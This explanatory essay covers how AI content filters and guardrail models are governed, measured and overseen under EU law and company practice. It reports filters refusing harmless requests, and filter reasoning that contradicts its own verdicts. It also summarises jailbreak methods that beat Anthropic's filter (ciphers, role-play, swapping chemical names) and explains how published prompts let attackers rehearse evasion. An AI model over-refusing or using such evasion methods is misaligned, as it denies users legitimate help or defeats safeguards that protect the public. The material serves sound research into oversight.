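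OpenAI's own reporting doesn't settle the question. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ordinary ChatGPT conversations, ChatGPT's search function, custom GPTs, a developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. It says users may challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 but doesn't identify which ones.

The designation could still apply to the filters indirectly. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of search. If so, the Commission could ask how often the filters block harmless questions.

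### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, offers another route. It restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Companies can make such decisions only in certain circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent, and must normally let the person contest the result and have a human intervene.

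In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered how this applies when one company calculates a score and another acts on it (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a low score for someone who then failed to get a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have to.

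A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned what an explanation must include (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used their personal data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

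Neither case involved a content filter, so applying the rulings to filters is an inference. The inference is strongest when a vendor scores people. Suppose a vendor scores users' accounts for fraud risk, and an online marketplace automatically bans every seller above a certain score. The vendor resembles SCHUFA because the marketplace relies on a score it can't explain, and sellers who lose their accounts can lose their income.

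The inference is much weaker for a blocked message, because a pupil who can't get help with an essay on Hamlet has probably not suffered an effect comparable to being refused credit. A vendor that only publishes a guardrail model for download is also unlike SCHUFA, because the deployer runs the model and the vendor never handles the pupil's data. Where staff read flagged conversations before reporting anyone to the police, as at OpenAI, the inference would depend on whether they really decide for themselves or usually follow the software.

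The second ruling would suit text filters fairly well, because a company could often test which words changed the result. Most people can use an explanation like "Your message would have passed without this sentence", but attackers can use it too, so AI companies would resist giving it for questions about weapons. The Court's approach to trade secrets suggests a compromise, in which a regulator sees the full explanation and the user only part of it.

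### Can a human reviewer correct the software?

Both the DSA and the GDPR rely on people to catch the software's errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the job these policies give them. They often accept bad advice from an algorithm and reject good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's reasoning don't reliably help. Requiring human oversight can then make matters worse, because it reassures the public about a flawed system and shifts the blame to the employee who approved its output.

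Newer evidence is more mixed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments comparing people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so their AI systems were much weaker than current ones.

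For filters, this suggests using reviewers where they have information that the software lacks, such as knowledge of local slang or the purpose of a post. Appeals can supply some of it. At the Oversight Board's suggestion, Meta began letting users explain the context of a removed post when they appeal. In February 2024, it received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and about 80% of the users gave an explanation. Of those, one in three said the post was a joke, and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. Some were surely lying, but an explanation lets a reviewer consider a possibility that the classifier may have missed.

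The law doesn't guarantee that a person will read the explanation. Article 20 requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. A platform might try to comply by having software propose an answer to each complaint and a few employees approve thousands of these answers a day, which is the kind of oversight Green found least reason to trust.

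## What can keep a filter to the policy it was given?

A successful appeal may get one pupil's question about Hamlet answered, but unless someone changes the filter, it will block the next pupil who asks. Companies can also try to keep a filter close to its written policy from the start. They can give it the policy text directly, control who changes its settings, measure its errors, and limit what it can do without human involvement. Some of these controls are in use, and others are only proposals.

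### Giving the filter the rule itself

Some guardrail models read the policy from their instructions instead of learning it from labelled examples. In October 2025 OpenAI released two such models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that anyone can download. A deployer supplies a policy and the content to check, and the model writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating. The forum only has to edit the policy text to change the rule. The tutoring company could write that pupils may discuss suicide in literature but that the chatbot must never describe methods.

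OpenAI developed this approach for its own use in a tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI often launches a model with a strict policy and adjusts the policy as it learns more about the risks, which takes less time than retraining a classifier. In some recent launches, this kind of reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing power. To save money in areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content for Safety Reasoner to review. If a small classifier misses something, Safety Reasoner never checks it against the policy.

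Models trained to read policies handle unfamiliar rules much better than older guardrail models. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained one partly on invented business policies, with rules such as "Do not give discounts", and tested it on rules it had not seen. Its F1 score was 73.1 out of 100, compared with 13.1 for Llama Guard 3.

Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, found that DynaGuard's largest version judged 80.1% of cases correctly on its makers' test but only 64.1% on a new test they had built, where guessing would get about half right. Their own model also did better on its makers' test, scoring 89.3% there and 71.8% on DynaGuard's. The tests differ in kind, since the new one involves judging whether an AI agent's recorded actions broke the rules. Still, a deployer who has just written a rule should expect accuracy closer to the lower figures.

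Longer policies are harder to apply. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, paired 1,000 conversations with policies of increasing difficulty and asked models to name exactly the rules each conversation broke. The table shows how often the models got the whole list right.

| Policy | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
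| About 16 independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| About 29 rules, some with exceptions or conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| About 33 such rules in invented terminology | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

This scoring is harsh, because a typical conversation broke about six rules and a model that found five of them got no credit. A service that only needs to know whether to block a message could do much better than these figures. Companies have also released stronger general models since the test. But real policies have many exceptions, such as Meta's for nudity in posts about breast cancer, so the fall from 38.6% to 2.0% should worry anyone who pastes a whole rulebook into a filter.

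Checking one rule at a time mostly solves that problem, but it takes about 29 checks instead of one. Somebody must also decide beforehand which exceptions belong to which rule, and that is part of interpreting the policy. Even with simple rules, GPT-5.5 sometimes made mistakes, such as treating a claim that a chatbot had quoted or denied as one it had endorsed.

To stop a model from falling back on its default policy, *AdaGuard* and *SingGuard* both train it on the same content under different rules, so that the right verdict changes with the rule. A deployer can run a quick test based on the same idea by rewriting a rule to permit what it used to forbid, then running the same messages again. If the verdicts stay the same, the filter isn't following the deployer's policy.

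### Does the explanation match the verdict?

A filter's explanation can contradict its decision, so a filter that explains itself may be harder to supervise than it looks. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this failure. In under-enforcement, the filter's reasoning identifies a request as harmful, but the filter labels it safe. In over-enforcement, the reasoning supports allowing a request, but the filter blocks it.

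Wang and colleagues scored whether each explanation applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from it. Verdicts were less accurate when these scores were low. Ordinary training on worked explanations left both kinds of mismatch. The team reduced them by discarding inconsistent training examples and then adjusting the parts of the model that link its reasoning to its verdict. In the larger of their two main models, the second step raised the average F1 score on users' prompts only from 81.1 to 81.6, so measuring accuracy alone would have shown little of the improvement in consistency. Automated evaluators produced the consistency scores, and the team says broader human checking would strengthen them.

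An explanation can also cite a rule that isn't in the policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning may contain invented language that doesn't reflect the policy they were asked to interpret. Software could catch some of these cases by checking that every quoted rule appears in the policy. But even an explanation that fits both the policy and the verdict may not describe what caused the verdict. Changing the rule and checking whether the verdict changes gives better evidence of the cause than reading the model's explanation.

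### Training a classifier from a written constitution

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a written list of what to allow and what to block, which it calls a "constitution". The list in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), for example, allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many sample requests and answers of each kind. Anthropic then adds translations, versions that imitate known jailbreaks, and other variations, and trains the classifiers on the results.

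| Method | Where the rule is | How to change it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples | In the labellers' judgements | Relabel and retrain | Old labels outlive the rule |
| Constitution | In a list used to generate examples | Edit the list, generate new examples, retrain | The classifier learns something slightly different from the list |
| Policy as input | In the model's instructions | Edit the text | The model misreads long or unusual rules |

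OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A company may therefore have to choose between being able to change a rule in minutes and having its filter apply the rule more accurately.

Anthropic's first prototype refused too many harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company reduced the problem partly by greatly expanding the list of harmless content. The improved version refused an extra 0.38% of a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19, an increase that could have been due to chance. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that a later version refused only 0.05% of real traffic.

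The method can help a classifier follow a written rule, but it does nothing to keep the rule narrow, as the launch version of Fable 5's biology filter showed. It can also aid accountability, because outsiders could compare the written rule with the filter's behaviour if the company published it. The 2025 paper includes its constitution on chemical weapons in an appendix. Anthropic described the revised biology constitution in August 2026 but did not publish it.

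### Who may move a setting

A clear rule does little good if anyone on the safety team can change the filter's threshold without telling anybody. Five controls would make such changes easier to trace.

| Control | Status | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each threshold | Proposal | Two-person authorisation for some security measures at Anthropic |
| A stated cost ratio between the two errors | Proposal | China's limits on both error rates |
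| A public log of changes to settings | Proposal | Occasional announcements, such as Anthropic's about Fable 5 |
| Advance notice of large changes | Used occasionally | YouTube's warning in March 2020 |
| An expiry date for emergency settings | Proposal | Meta's undated promise in 2023 that its lower thresholds were temporary |

Companies may already assign owners and keep logs internally, but outsiders have no way to check. Anthropic lists change management and two-party authorisation among its measures to prevent theft of its models. It could apply the same procedures to a filter's threshold.

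Companies' published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle catastrophic risks, suggest that such records are uncommon even for bigger decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Some commitments had become weaker between versions, and without a log explaining the changes, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether they were sensible. It was often unclear who had the final say. The scores reflect only what companies wrote down, so actual practice may be better or worse.

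Suppose a social media platform faces a wave of abuse after a terrorist attack and lowers its threshold for hiding comments. Its change record might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Setting | Score above which software hides a comment as hostile |
| Change | From 80% to 40% on 8 March, using classifier version 12 |
| Scope | Two neighbouring countries, all languages |
| Reason | Hostile comments have risen eightfold and reviewers can't keep up |
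| Cost ratio | Before: wrongly hiding a comment is 4 times as bad as missing a hostile one. Now: a miss is 1.5 times as bad as wrongly hiding a comment |
| Expected effect | 40,000 more comments hidden a day, about 18,000 of them harmless |
| Owner and approver | Head of comment safety, with approval from the head of policy |
| Protection for users | No account penalties for comments that only software has judged |
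| Public notice | Same day, giving the rule, places, direction and end date, but not the scores |
| Check | After 7 days, reviewers label 500 of the newly hidden comments in each main language |
| Expiry | Returns to 80% after 30 days unless the owner and approver both sign a renewal with new figures |

Meta gave users a similar protection during the Gaza war. The Oversight Board noted that Meta withheld the usual strikes against users' accounts when its software removed their posts for matching a stored item.

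Suppose the check after seven days finds that 55% of the newly hidden comments in one language were hostile, but only 30% in another. For every 100 such comments in the first language, the platform prevented 82.5 units of harm by hiding 55 hostile comments, at 1.5 units each, and caused 45 units by wrongly hiding the other 45. In the second language it prevented 45 units and caused 70, so it should raise the threshold there even though the crisis continues. The 30% figure also shows that the classifier's scores are too high in that language, because at least 40% of comments scoring above 40% should have been hostile. BSR suspected a similar problem with Meta's Arabic classifiers.

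Without the stated ratio, managers could have argued indefinitely about whether 30% was good enough. They could still choose a ratio to justify a decision they had already made, but they would have to do so under their own names.

These controls can fail in other ways. Renewing an emergency setting can become routine, and a fixed expiry date can restore the old threshold while people are still in danger. A named owner may be blamed for a change they had no power to refuse. In a sudden crisis, notice can be given only on the day of the change. A log that records only thresholds would miss updates to the underlying model, which can multiply wrongful flags while the threshold stays the same. The log should also cover model versions, harm categories and the wording of instructions.

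### Measuring both kinds of error

A company that checks only what its filter flagged can learn how many flags were right, but not how much the filter missed, because the misses are all in the traffic the filter let through. To measure both, the company needs to check a random sample of the flagged traffic and another of the traffic let through.

Suppose a service handles N items and its filter flags F of them. Reviewers find that a share a of the flagged sample breaks the rules, and so does a share m of the unflagged sample. The filter has caught about a × F violations and missed about m × (N − F), so the share it catches is

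a × F / (a × F + m × (N − F))

The share of harmless items that it wrongly flags is

(1 − a) × F / ((1 − a) × F + (1 − m) × (N − F))

Both formulas use a and m, so one sample is not enough to estimate either error rate. When harm is rare, the second rate is easy to estimate because almost everything is harmless, but the first is much harder.

In the earlier example of 10 million requests, the filter caught 950 harmful ones and missed 50 among about 9.9 million unflagged requests. If reviewers read 10,000 of the unflagged requests at random, they would probably find no harmful ones. That result would be compatible with as many as about 3 in every 10,000 unflagged requests being harmful, or nearly 3,000 misses in total. The company would know only that its filter caught between a quarter and all of the harmful requests.

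Reviewers can find more of the filter's misses by reading extra items that scored just below the threshold, but they then have to adjust the estimated miss rate for the extra sampling. This won't find disguised requests that score very low, so the company also has to plant test attacks, which show only how the filter handles tricks its testers know.

Meta publishes more about its moderation errors than most companies do. It has people label samples of the content it acted on and reports the share of removals that were correct. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), this share was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. Meta also estimates how often users see violating content, which partly shows how much its moderation misses.

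The same errors can look large or small depending on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one removal in ten was wrong, but also that fewer than one in every 1,000 posts and other items was wrongly removed. With hundreds of billions of items a quarter, the second figure could still mean hundreds of millions of mistakes. A global average can also hide a classifier's failures in one dialect. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that AI will help measure rule-breaking content in future reports. If the measuring system misses the same content as the filter, that content won't appear in the figures.

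Under the Digital Services Act, Facebook and YouTube also publish the share of violations their software catches. Anthropic's 0.38% and 0.05% are refusal rates, which set upper limits on the share of requests wrongly refused. But these figures come from earlier, narrower classifiers, and there are still no published error rates for Fable 5's filters on ordinary traffic or for OpenAI's monitor.

### Limiting what the software can do alone

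A monitor that can only flag doesn't need to be as accurate as one that can also close accounts, since someone whose account is wrongly closed can lose their livelihood. A company can let software take quick, reversible steps, such as holding a post for an hour, and require a named person to approve a permanent ban or a report to the police. OpenAI already has staff decide whether to make a police report.

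Human approval works only if the person has time to read the case and is free to say no. A monitor that can only flag actions is a poor defence against fast harm, such as an AI agent deleting a database, because software may have to stop the action before anyone can look.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement, announced in September 2026, that divides power differently. Anthropic's software looks for patterns of serious misuse, but customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts. Flags go directly to the customer, whose staff review them, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. Banks and law firms wanted this because regulations often restrict who may see their data.

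Sending flags to the business customer gives the final judgement to people who know what the work was for. This suits a bank worried about a dishonest employee or stolen passwords. It works less well if the customer is misusing the model, because the flag then goes to the culprit. The arrangement covers monitoring for businesses, so it doesn't help someone with a personal account whose question a filter has blocked.

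Outside auditors could check whether these controls work by drawing their own samples of traffic, labeling them without seeing the filter's verdicts, and comparing the live settings with the change log. Most companies' frameworks don't promise even an internal audit; Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 a score of zero for it. Anthropic has an independent certificate, ISO/IEC 42001, for its general management of AI, but this doesn't establish how often a particular filter is wrong. In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, so outside scrutiny of such systems is possible.

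The law has begun to require some outside checks. California's SB-53 makes large AI developers publish their safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate one, though Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what counts as a violation. These frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, so a company could follow its own while its filter kept blocking essays about Hamlet.

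### Would openness help people get round the filter?

Companies have a serious reason to resist many of these controls, because anything they tell the public also reaches attackers. A spammer who knows that a filter ignores accounts older than a week will wait eight days before sending spam. Someone seeking help with a weapon can do far more damage with the same kind of knowledge. But the risk depends on what companies disclose.

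| What the company discloses | What the public gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| That a filter exists, and when it acts | Users can rephrase or ask elsewhere | Attackers learn which attempts failed |
| The rule in ordinary words | People can argue about the rule and spot departures from it | Usually little, unless the rule reveals an easily faked signal |
| Overall error rates | People can judge the tradeoff | Little, though miss rates for each type of attack would point to weak spots |
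| Exact workings, such as scores, thresholds and full instructions | Experts can reproduce decisions | Attackers can rehearse until something works |

Anthropic's experience with its chemical weapons filter suggests that publishing a rule needn't make a filter easy to beat. The company released its paper, with the filter's written rules (its "constitution") in the appendix, and in February 2025 invited the public to attack a demonstration version. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people eventually did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Their most successful methods included ciphers, role-play and swapping the names of dangerous chemicals for harmless words, all of which an attacker could try without reading the rules.

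Feedback probably helped the participants more. An automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough to count, and Anthropic pointed out that a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to learn that. Telling users when a filter has acted also gives attackers feedback, though less than the grader did. Anthropic hid its safeguard on AI development for this reason. The company can limit how much attackers learn by watching for accounts that repeatedly trigger the filter.

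Publishing error rates is easier to defend, because the rate of wrongful blocks is of little use to attackers. For missed violations, a company could publish a single rate for each broad category and show the breakdown by type of attack only to an auditor.

A rule is harder to separate from its exact workings when the filter reads its policy from a prompt. If a deployer uses gpt-oss-safeguard and publishes its full instructions, an attacker can download the same model and practise evading the filter in private, without risking an account. The deployer can avoid this by publishing the rule in plain language and sharing the instructions only with auditors, who would have to check that the two mean the same thing.
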